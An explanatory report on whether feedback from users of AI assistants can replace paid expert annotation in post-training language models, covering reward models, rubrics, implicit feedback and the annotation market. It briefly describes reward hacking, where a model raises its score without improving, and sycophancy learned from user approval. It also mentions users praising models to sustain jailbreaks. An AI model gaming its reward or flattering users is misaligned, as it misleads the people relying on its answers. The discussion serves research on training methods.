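# Can feedback from users of AI assistants replace expert annotation in training language models?

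## How human judgments train a model, and what it would mean for users to supply them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train a model to be an assistant like ChatGPT in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue documents from a very large collection of text. It gains broad knowledge but doesn't learn to answer questions consistently. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. This stage relies heavily on human judgment. People write example answers for the model to imitate, compare its answers with one another, correct them, or specify what a good answer must contain.

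AI companies first bought these judgments from crowd workers. Increasingly they buy expert annotation, meaning judgments, example answers, corrections or grading criteria that people with professional knowledge of the task are paid to write. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists now do this work at high hourly rates. Another possible source is user feedback, which is any sign of how good an answer was that people give while using a deployed assistant. They press a thumbs-up button, complain, rephrase the question, or copy the answer and close the window. Some researchers hold that this feedback will become more valuable than the work of hired annotators while costing little extra to collect. The dispute concerns the quality and reliability of the reward signal, which is the score that training pushes the model to increase, whatever its source.

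### From a judgment to a trained model

The procedure took its familiar form at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers there post-trained the model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are example answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 requests. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 requests. A ranking breaks up into preference pairs (two answers to one request, one marked as better), so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a request and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate the answer. In the last step, the language model answered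 about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no new human labels because the reward model had already been trained on the contractors' judgments.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Pairs of contractors made the same choice in 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on the choices of one group of contractors predicted the choices of others 69.6% of the time.

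Most of the requests in this project came from OpenAI's customers, who typed them into a test interface that carried a notice about training. Contractors supplied the judgments. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor who reads only the request may misjudge what its writer wanted, and the argument for user feedback starts from this problem.

To learn from a preference pair, a reward model needs a rule that connects two scores with one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in the following form. Here *r* stands for the reward of an answer, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

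$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand expression is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.9. The difference is 1.1, *e* to the power of −1.1 is about 0.33, and 1 divided by 1.33 is 0.75. The reward model thus predicts that three people in four will choose A. Once the annotator's choice is recorded, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.29. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.39, and training adjusts the scores more. Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality, so it cannot distinguish two people who want different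 things from one person who is unsure.

Optimization then searches for the language model π that earns the highest average reward, less a penalty for moving away from its starting point π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

In this expression, *x* is a request, *y* is an answer, D_KL measures how far the answer probabilities of the two models differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble the ones it learned from. If training moves the language model too far from those answers, it may produce answers that score well but are no better. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without doing better at what it was meant to measure. The danger does not depend on who supplied the judgments, since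 a lawyer's comparison and a customer's click are both indirect measures of an answer's quality.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as β times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under the starting model. Developers put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

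Some tasks don't need a human to judge each answer, because a computer can check it automatically, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a sum with the correct result. Developers call the outcome of such a check a verifiable reward. The choice between experts and users matters much less for these tasks than for most professional writing, which can't be checked this way.

### One request, two routes

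Suppose a freelance web designer asks an assistant for a contract clause that limits what a client can claim from her if the site fails. The model could write a short draft that caps her liability at the project fee in two plain sentences, or a longer one that sets the same cap but adds exceptions for the kinds of loss that the law does not let a party exclude. Under the law that governs her contract, a cap without those exceptions is void, but neither draft names that law.

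In expert annotation, a contract lawyer may read two drafts and mark the longer one as better. This produces one preference pair, which doesn't record the lawyer's reason. A reward model trained on many such pairs may learn that lawyers prefer drafts with exceptions, or only that they prefer longer drafts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit to length, formatting and annotators' biases.

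The lawyer may instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of legal and financial questions for which the company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals. For each question, an expert wrote between 10 and 30 yes-or-no criteria, sorted each into one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then gave it a weight between −10 and +10. A second expert reviewed and edited the rubric. When independent experts later marked each criterion as valid or not, agreement reached 93.9%.

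An LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers, then checks each draft against the list. Suppose four of the lawyer's criteria are a stated cap (+9), the necessary exceptions (+6), a named governing law (+3) and a citation of a statute that does not apply (−8). Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a draft's score is the sum of the absolute weights of the good properties it has and the bad ones it avoids, divided by the sum of all the absolute weights, here 26. The longer draft gets (9 + 6 + 8)/26, or 0.88, and the short draft gets (9 + 8)/26, or 0.65. The training signal now includes the reason for the lawyer's preference. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion.

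The lawyer can also write a rubric once and have it used to grade many answers. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to every request, and an LLM judge graded them all. The criteria do not have to be written by an expert. On a set of medical conversations, a model trained on rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%. A model trained on rubrics that a language model had derived from reference answers scored 35.9%, but the score fell to 32.0% when the language model had no reference answers. Expert knowledge still mattered in that experiment, but it could be supplied once, in the reference answer.

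Expert grades also contain some noise. Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts grade the same answers to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.589. OpenAI's o4-mini, which the researchers went on to use as their LLM judge, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.603.

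When users supply the judgments, nobody hires a lawyer. The designer may give explicit feedback by using a control made for it, such as a thumbs-up button or a choice between two drafts shown side by side. Most of her feedback will be implicit, meaning that developers infer it from what she writes or does next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, study implicit feedback because asking people for ratings can disrupt their work. The data come from interaction logs, which are stored records of conversations between users and a deployed model.

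Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted written feedback into five types, and the designer could produce any of them. She might rephrase her request, correct the draft ("No, cap it at the fee for this project"), object without saying what is wrong, ask whether the clause covers lost data, or say thanks. The researchers found 101 cases in 77 of 223 logged conversations: 37 rephrased requests, 24 questions for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 objections without explanation and only 9 expressions of approval. They think users have a practical motive, since a correction may get them a better answer and thanks will not.

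One way to turn such a message into a reward signal is to have a model rewrite the draft to address the complaint, then store the rewrite and the original as a preference pair. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need a pair. In its example, a user demands a one-word answer, YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its original answer with and without the complaint in its input. Training discourages the words that the complaint makes less probable.

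Other reactions give the developer less information. If the designer pastes the clause into her own word processor and edits it there, the assistant's developer doesn't see the changes. If she closes the window, the log doesn't show whether she was content or gave up. Even a written reply can fail to help. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a single user turn may give no reliable basis for a lasting change to the model.

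A reply can also be right for one person and wrong for another. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model should not learn from this to make all pasta vegan. The researchers used a language model to sort feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applicable to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer accepted 86.1% of the classifications in a sample of 165. The designer's remark about the project fee is also specific to one user, because another freelancer may have good reasons to accept a higher cap.

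| | Expert compares drafts | Expert writes a rubric | User gives explicit feedback | User gives implicit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the record holds | One preference pair, without the reason | Weighted criteria that apply to any number of drafts | A rating of one draft, or a choice between two | A correction, rephrased request, edit or silence that still needs interpretation |
| Who judges | A lawyer who will never use the clause | A lawyer sets the criteria, a colleague reviews them, an LLM judge applies them | The designer | The designer, as read by a classifying model |
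| With what knowledge | Contract law, but only the typed request to show the designer's situation | The same | Her project and client, usually little law | The same, plus whatever she finds out while using the draft |
| When | Later, outside the conversation | Before the model trains on the request | Moments after reading | During the rest of the conversation |
| With what motive | Pay, and the prospect of more work | The same | Goodwill, annoyance or habit | A clause that she can use |

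The designer knows things the lawyer cannot see, such as whether her client has already agreed to a higher cap. She probably does not know that the short draft is void, and if she ever finds out, it will be in a dispute months after the log ends. She may well choose the short draft because it is easy to read and seems to protect her completely. Training on many choices like hers would favour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Some users also praise a model to influence what it does next. Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests that drew praise in one large log were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its safety rules, and that users gave the praise to encourage the model to continue.

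### The claim that users will do better

Researchers were building chatbots that learned from the people who talked to them before ChatGPT existed. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a small-talk chatbot at Facebook that collected its own training examples. After every message, it estimated how satisfied the other person was. If the estimate was above a threshold, the person's message became an example for the chatbot to imitate. If it was below, the chatbot apologized and asked, "What should I have said instead?" It learned to predict the answers to this question as a side task.

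The researchers measured how often the chatbot picked the right reply from 20 candidates. After training on 131,000 examples from conversations between humans, its accuracy was 44.7%, and 60,000 additional examples of each new kind raised this to 46.3%. When it started with only 20,000 human examples, the same additions raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%, so feedback helped more when ordinary training data was scarce. Adding 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped about as much as adding 60,000 messages to imitate. Training the chatbot on its own replies made it worse, even when the researchers kept only those with high estimated satisfaction.

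Hancock and colleagues envisioned deployments in which such examples would outnumber the annotated ones by a hundred to one, "at minimal cost". Their experiment did not test this, because the people who chatted with the deployed system were crowd workers instructed to talk naturally. The satisfaction estimate was also based on 1,000 ratings from crowd workers. The results are good evidence that a model can learn from corrections in plain language, but they provide little evidence about whether unpaid people with tasks of their own would supply them.

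Later logs suggest that many users do give feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared conversations from 2023 with a sample of 100 from the 2019 chatbot and found feedback more than twice as often in the newer set. They expect feedback to become more common as models improve and people talk to them more naturally. But the people in the two sets also differed, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

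The strongest statement of the claim came from researchers at Meta. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), who include Jason Weston, a co-author of the 2019 chatbot paper, wrote that "future models must learn from natural human interaction". They argue that annotators give their own opinions in artificial settings, that these judgments stay fixed while needs change, and that the supply grows only with the labelling budget. Conversations, they say, come from real tasks, show what a person wants over time, and multiply with use. In support, they improved a small model by training it on logged conversations. They also predict that people will offer more feedback once they know that models learn from it. Open approval is rare for now. It made up 1.25% of user messages in the log they studied, while 26.5% were new attempts at an earlier request that included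 some feedback.

Other researchers doubt that user feedback is clean enough to train on. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they tried it, and called the feedback "noisy" in their title. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the feedback helps models correct their answers, and that LLM judges often fail to detect the corrections.

### What "replace" could mean

Much of the disagreement is about how complete the replacement has to be. Under full replacement, users supply the whole reward signal. No lawyer reviews a liability clause at any point, and a missing exception is found only if designers notice it. Neither of the two founding papers went this far, because the 2019 chatbot depended on ratings from hired workers and Meta's researchers used an existing reward model to filter their data.

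Under audited replacement, users supply most of the training signal and experts check it. A lawyer might read a few hundred of the clauses that users accepted and count how many were sound. If users had often accepted unsound clauses, the developer could give acceptance less weight, or stop training on legal requests until the lawyer had written a rubric for them. The cost would depend on the number of checks rather than the number of conversations. The weakness of this arrangement is that a sample of a few hundred can easily miss rare but serious errors.

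Under partial replacement, users judge what they can evaluate when they receive an answer, such as the tone of an email or the length of a summary, and experts judge the rest. Dividing the work this way is difficult because one request can need both kinds of judgment. A designer who asks for a contract clause can judge best whether it suits her project, but a lawyer is better placed to say whether a court would enforce it.

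## What the market record shows about cost and expertise

Developers don't have to pay for the judgments they get from users. How much this saves depends on who would otherwise have made those judgments.

### Why cheap labels lost their value

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 using the work of about 40 contractors. A year later, Meta bought judgments on a far larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 1.4 million comparisons, and for each one the annotator also marked how much better the preferred answer was. The researchers used only 27,540 written example answers. They compared 180 of these with answers from the model trained on them, found that the model's answers were often just as good, and shifted annotators' time from writing to comparing.

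Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labels that OpenAI used to make ChatGPT less toxic, according to Goldman (2024) in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*. Language models then became a cheaper source of simple labels than people. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sort tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the author's stance. Across 6,183 texts, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price.

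The researchers measured accuracy against labels from trained research assistants, so the experiment still relied on skilled people for the correct answers. Sorting tweets is also easier than judging a contract clause. But much paid annotation was simple sorting, and laboratories had little reason to keep buying it from people once a model could do it for a fraction of a cent.

The finding also implies that a developer who only wants an ordinary reader's opinion of an answer may get it more cheaply from an LLM judge than by searching interaction logs. A user's reaction is worth extracting when it contains information a model could not have had, such as the fee that the web designer's client has agreed to pay.

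As models improved, finding faults in their answers also took more knowledge. Matt Shumer, who ran a start-up that made an AI writing assistant, told Goldman in 2024 that middle-school-level data had once been good enough, but that his company had since needed high-school, college and finally expert work. William Falcon of Lightning AI, an AI development platform, told her that anything with high stakes, such as legal advice, needs an expert's label. Labelling costs rose by 40% in a year at one start-up building a trainer for dementia carers, because it needed gerontologists and experienced carers. Felicis, a venture capital firm that invested in the expert-data company Mercor, argues that high-volume labelling by generalists has brought diminishing returns for some time. Felicis profits if laboratories agree, whereas the companies that complained to Goldman were paying for the labelling.

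Many annotators now have university degrees. Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which the consultancy Oxford Economics prepared using the data company's figures, includes a survey of 914 annotators in the United States. Of these, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce, and more than 40% had a master's degree or a doctorate. All of them worked on Scale's own platform, Outlier, so the survey may not describe annotators elsewhere, and a degree doesn't prove that an annotator is working in the field they studied.

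### What professionals are paid

Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI laboratories, lists average pay of $111 an hour on its page for experts. It gives a figure of $31 for AI trainers in general (the usual name for paid annotators in job advertisements), calculated from pay data on the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, contrasts the two figures. It also drew on a Fast Company interview in which Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the company's average at about $125.

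Mercor's website claimed a different average, $86, in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and the company gave a figure of $105 for CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. The differences may reflect rising pay, or Mercor may sometimes average advertised rates and sometimes contracted ones. The company has an interest in reporting a high figure because it competes for professionals who already earn good salaries.

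Deel, an international hiring and payroll company, has published broader pay data on more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organizations. According to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, 30% of the trainers earned between $15 and $20 an hour, 19% earned between $50 and $75, and only 6% earned more than $100. Mercor's average therefore describes the top of the market. The job board AITraining.jobs, in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, found a median of $50 across 3,262 rates advertised on 49 platforms in December 2026.

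Rates vary by profession, and even more by platform. The table below combines Mercor's advertisements, as Dagens PS and CBS News reported them, with three other sources. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* gives rates that Bloomberg collected. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports listings from Mercor's competitors Surge AI and Alignerr in *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*. The last column shows the median rate that each platform advertised over the four weeks to 4 December 2026, taken from *The AI Training Rate Card* by AITraining.jobs.

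| Field | Advertised hourly rates | Lowest and highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $110–250 at Mercor (Dagens PS); up to $350 in psychiatry (CBS News) | $37 and $180 |
| Law | $60–150 at Mercor (Dagens PS); up to $400 for a civil rights attorney (PYMNTS) | $20 and $141 |
| Finance | $60–180 at Mercor (Dagens PS); $300–500 for investment bankers at Surge (Al Bayan) | $18 and $180 |
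| Software | Up to $120 (PYMNTS) | $30 and $110 |
| Science | $170 in condensed matter physics (PYMNTS); up to $200 for chemists with advanced degrees at Alignerr (Al Bayan) | – |
| General review work | $50 at Mercor (CBS News) | – |

The platforms recruit in different countries, which explains only part of the gap in the last column. Even among roles open to residents of the United States, the median for law, medicine and finance was $300 at Surge and $24 at another platform, Volga Partners. A reader can tell little from the job title alone about what a laboratory pays for "a lawyer's judgment", or about how experienced the lawyer is. Mercor required at least two years of clinical practice in the United States for its *Medical Expert* role, listed at $130 to $180 an hour.

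Workers can also take home less than the advertised rate. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, which is based on interviews with more than 30 workers, 科技迷M (2026) found that pay at Mercor tended to fall and time limits tended to shrink as a project went on. One copywriter's rate dropped by $8 an hour when she moved to a project with harder tasks. Some workers turned off the time-tracking software and finished tasks unpaid to avoid seeming slow. The Turkish news site bianet describes a client that cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over.

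These conditions also affect the quality of the data. One retail specialist's time limit fell from eight hours a task to five, and then to three and a half. She told 科技迷M's interviewer that she had started asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her questions so that the chatbots could not answer them. A laboratory that buys such work pays expert rates for something a chatbot has partly done. Data companies forbid the practice because their customers are paying for human expertise, but their employees describe a constant struggle to filter it out.

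### From ranking answers to building workplaces

Experts now spend much less time ranking model outputs and much more time writing the criteria for judging them. 科技迷M links the change to the success of training on code, where verifiable rewards let models learn by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such check, so AI companies paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work contains. Mercor's listing for investment bankers reads, "Your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against." Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* reports that Mercor also takes this approach to poetry, paying poets $150 an hour, and discusses why laboratories need rubrics more than raw text.

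A single task can take hours. In the copywriter's first project, several hundred people invented user requests and wrote an ideal answer and a detailed rubric for each. Other workers reviewed the results. For some projects, experts write reasoning traces, which explain every step towards the ideal answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud.

Laboratories often want rubrics only for requests that their models still get wrong, so the expert must first find one. Workers call these requests stumpers, and they are getting harder to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge, told Fast Company that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve within two years. He then enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT and gets an answer half an hour later, according to Dagens PS.

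The most elaborate product is the training environment, a simulated workplace in which a model attempts whole tasks and gets a score for the result. To create the contents, Mercor has a team of lawyers, consultants or bankers act out a project. One team produced more than a hundred files (emails, minutes, forecasts, presentations) for an invented mining company that was considering a move into data centres. One worker remembered 16-hour days. A second team then used the files to devise tasks that the model failed, and wrote a rubric and an ideal answer for each. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune. Deeptune's staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

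Once a team has built a training environment, a model can practise in it many times without any new human judgment. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, notes that some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain settings. If they are right, laboratories will need fewer judgments from both experts and users on tasks that a team can simulate, but they will still need expertise in designing the tasks and the checks. A user who complains about one answer doesn't supply that expertise, although designers may well learn from complaints which tasks to simulate.

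### How much laboratories spend

These accounts don't give any laboratory's annotation budget, so estimates start from vendors' revenue. According to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Scale had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Dagens PS, citing Fast Company, reports that Surge has passed $1 billion in revenue without venture capital. Oxford Economics estimated the world annotation market at between $8.2 billion and $15.1 billion in 2024, but that estimate includes annotation of medical scans and images for self-driving cars, and it relies partly on data from Scale.

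Mercor grew fastest. Asplund estimated in *LinkedIn for data labelers* that its annualized revenue was $50 million at the end of 2024, 50 times what it had been a year earlier. By June 2026 annualized revenue was $2 billion, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 summarizes. The same document puts actual revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that first-half revenue came from companies that build AI models. In November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

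Some of these numbers roughly agree with each other. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At annualized revenue of $2 billion, that would be about $3.7 million a day, close to the "over $4 million" a day that the company claims on its website. Sacra, the investment research firm for which Asplund wrote, counts more than 30,000 contractors active each week. At $105 an hour, payouts of $4 million a day would cover about nine hours of work a week for each of them, a plausible amount for people with other jobs. However, all of the inputs trace back to Mercor, so the agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent.

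Mercor's rapid growth is well supported, but the exact rate is uncertain because some of the reported figures conflict. 茄子 reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier. That would put the first half of 2025 at about $361 million and leave less than $253 million for the second half, so revenue would have had to fall during a year of rapid growth. For annualized revenue four months before June 2026, Dagens PS gives $1 billion and bianet gives $760 million.

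Zhu and Kang tried to compare spending on human data with spending on computing. They took the combined estimated revenue of Scale, Surge, Mercor, Labelbox and similar companies as the industry's labelling cost. For computing, they added up the reported cost of the final training runs of leading models released in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They estimate that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing, and that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while computing costs grew 1.3-fold.

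The 88-fold figure is a poor measure of the industry's growth. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor largely drove it, and they don't expect such growth to continue. But on Asplund's estimate, Mercor added about $49 million in 2024, while Scale alone took in $870 million, so Mercor would have changed the industry total by only a few percent. The multiple must therefore depend heavily on how the calculation weights one very small company that grew very fast.

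The ratio of 3.1 is less fragile, but it too compares unlike things. Vendors' revenue can include work for customers who did not develop the models being compared, such as carmakers. The computing total leaves out data centres, failed experiments and all the research before a final run, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge. Including these would lower the ratio, perhaps to well below one.

Zhu and Kang also give figures for two individual models. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 training examples and cost about $500,000 in computing. At $100 each, human labels for those examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 examples, and labels for those would have cost $60,000 at the same price. The $100 price is an assumption, and neither team is known to have paid it. Zhu and Kang point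 out that even at $10 each, the labels would cost more than the computing. Their argument holds for small projects that buy every example from people, but developers can avoid much of the expense by having another model produce the examples.

### The price of one judgment

The price of a single comparison depends on the annotator's hourly rate, the time the comparison takes and the vendor's share. Mercor advertises $60 to $150 an hour for lawyers, with a midpoint of $105. At that midpoint, a contract lawyer who compares two drafts of a liability clause earns $26.25, assuming a careful comparison takes 15 minutes. If two-thirds of the vendor's revenue goes to contractors, the laboratory pays 1.5 times that, or about $39. With the same vendor share, it would pay $15 for a lawyer who earns $60 an hour and needs 10 minutes, and $300 for one who earns $400 an hour and needs half an hour.

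A developer doesn't pay an hourly rate for the user judgments in its logs, but it has to find them, check that they are meaningful and turn them into training data. The calculation below estimates how many preference pairs about contract drafting a developer could find in a million conversations it is allowed to use. It uses two shares from Don-Yehiya and colleagues that describe conversations in general, and contract requests may differ.

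| Step | Basis | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model searches for contract requests | Assumed: 1% of conversations, $0.001 per conversation | 10,000 conversations | $1,000 |
| A larger model looks for feedback | 35%, from the 77 in 223 conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in 2024; assumed price $0.01 | 3,500 | $100 |
| The same model drops feedback that applies only to its author | 48% kept, from their 2026 study | 1,680 | Included above |
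| It also drops unclear or insincere feedback | Assumed: half kept | 840 | Included above |
| A model rewrites each answer to form a pair | Assumed: $0.02 per answer | 840 pairs | $17 |
| A contract lawyer audits 200 pairs | $39.38 each, as calculated above | 840 pairs | $7,875 |

Without the audit, a pair costs $1.33, about a thirtieth of the lawyer's price. The audit brings the total to $8,992, or $10.70 a pair. The lawyer's time makes up almost 90% of that total, even though users made the judgments. Auditing 200 pairs costs the same however large the full dataset is, so a developer with ten times as many conversations would pay about $2.27 a pair.

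The audit may also show that some of the pairs are wrong. If the lawyer rejected 30% of the sample, the developer could expect about 588 of the 840 pairs to be sound, at $15.29 per sound pair, but wouldn't know which of the unchecked pairs were sound. For a developer with few users in a specialist field, the saving could disappear. If only one conversation in a thousand concerned contracts, the same million conversations would produce 84 pairs, and having a lawyer check them all would cost more than buying 84 comparisons outright.

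Rubrics narrow the gap by lowering the cost of expert feedback per score. Suppose the lawyer spends three and a half hours on a difficult request and its rubric, the shortest limit that the retail specialist was given. The laboratory pays about $551. Spread over 16 graded answers, as in Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, that is $34 an answer. If training used the request ten times, which is also an assumption, the cost would fall to $3.45 an answer. Expert knowledge that a developer can reuse may therefore cost no more per score than an audited complaint from a user. But the rubric covers only one request, while 840 complaints would come from many different contracts.

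### Why laboratories with millions of users still buy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among Mercor's main customers, according to 茄子, and all three run assistants with very many users. They could train on whatever feedback their terms and their users' settings allow, yet they still pay for experts. This is good evidence that user feedback can't currently replace expert annotation entirely, because the companies would have little reason to pay lawyers or physicians if their logs already supplied everything those experts could.

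Vendor revenue is much weaker evidence about the value of user feedback. Developers collect that feedback through their own products, so it never appears in a vendor's revenue, and a laboratory that relied on it heavily would look the same in these figures as one that ignored it. Some of the money also goes on evaluation. Mercor sells tests of what models can do as well as training data, and a laboratory might want experts for the tests even if users supplied all the training signal.

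Some paid work already combines the two sources, with users supplying the conversations and a paid annotator judging them. After her first project ended, the copywriter in 科技迷M's account graded what appeared to be real conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of them people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. She checked whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. The client evidently thought the conversations worth examining but didn't want to rely on the users' reactions alone, at least for this purpose.

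Experts may also lose some of their advantage once a model has learned from them. Al Bayan reports that projects in a speciality tend to shrink once the model has learned the skill. Carolina Pérez Sands, a speech and language consultant, said the model she corrected for Mercor depended on her noticeably less within weeks. Mercor expects AI model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, although it attributes this to new customers among start-ups and large businesses rather than to falling demand from model companies.

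In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, Foody gives another reason for the laboratories' purchases. He says that businesses such as Goldman Sachs don't want to hand over data that would let a model automate their work, so laboratories hire their former employees. He has an obvious interest in presenting his contractors as the solution. But if he is right, laboratories spend some of the money on experts because their use of customer data is limited, rather than because they think the data is poor. Mercor now also offers businesses a way to earn money from records of their own workflows, which suggests that it expects laboratories to pay for such records when the owners are willing to sell them.

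## The arguments for each source, and what theory says about their errors

Researchers disagree about whether users or experts give a better reward signal, and laboratories' purchases don't settle the question. Some researchers favour users, some favour experts, and some expect developers to need few judgments from either.

### The case for users

Jin and colleagues at Meta argue for user feedback because users know things that annotators don't, such as what the web designer has agreed with her client, and because real users make a wide variety of requests.

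To measure how varied real requests are, the researchers took 500 examples from each of three datasets, converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the distance between pairs. The average was 0.865 for logged ChatGPT conversations, 0.848 for HelpSteer2, a recent annotated dataset, and 0.751 for HH-RLHF, an older one. The ChatGPT conversations were the most varied, but HelpSteer2 came close.

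David Silver led the work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to expert ratings as "prejudgement", because the expert decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. A model trained this way can learn only what the expert already recognizes as good. If it finds a better approach that the expert underrates, training discourages that approach.

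Silver and Sutton would replace prejudgement with grounded rewards, which measure the results of the model's advice or actions. Their examples include a language student's exam results, resting heart rate and the strength of a new material. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting whether a cake tasted good or how tired they felt after exercise. Silver and Sutton expect such reports to lead to better help than an expert's judgement of the recipe in advance.

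This argument supports relying on feedback from a user who has baked the cake, but not from one who presses thumbs-up after reading the recipe, because she is also judging in advance and probably knows less about baking than the expert. The share of user feedback that is grounded therefore depends on the task. A programmer may run the suggested code within a minute and report the error in the chat, while the designer can't test her clause that quickly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* gives such an error report as an example of a useful follow-up.

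Users may also bring harder tasks as assistants improve. Silver and Sutton say that training data must keep getting better as a model gets stronger, because any fixed method of producing it soon falls behind. Users could meet this condition without anyone planning it, because once an assistant can write a clause, people start asking for whole contracts. Jin and colleagues expect people's behaviour to change as models become more capable, although they don't claim that the tasks will be harder. A whole contract is also harder to check than a clause, however, so the requests may become more valuable for training while users' verdicts on the results become less reliable.

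There is some mathematical support for learning from users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* proves that its method, which compares the model's word probabilities with and without the user's next message, maximizes the user's "latent reward". This reward is an unobserved score of how well the answer meets the standards behind the user's reactions. The proof needs idealized assumptions about how users respond and how the model interprets them. Even if those assumptions held, a designer who was pleased with a void clause would teach the model to write more void clauses.

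### The case for experts

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they depend on the assistant most when they are least able to evaluate it. Economists call a service a "credence good" if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Medical treatment and legal advice are standard examples. A user who can't see an error doesn't complain about it, and the log looks the same as it would after a good answer. A developer who treats the lack of complaint as approval then trains the model to repeat the error. A lawyer paid to spend 15 minutes looking for faults in a legal answer has a much better chance of finding the error.

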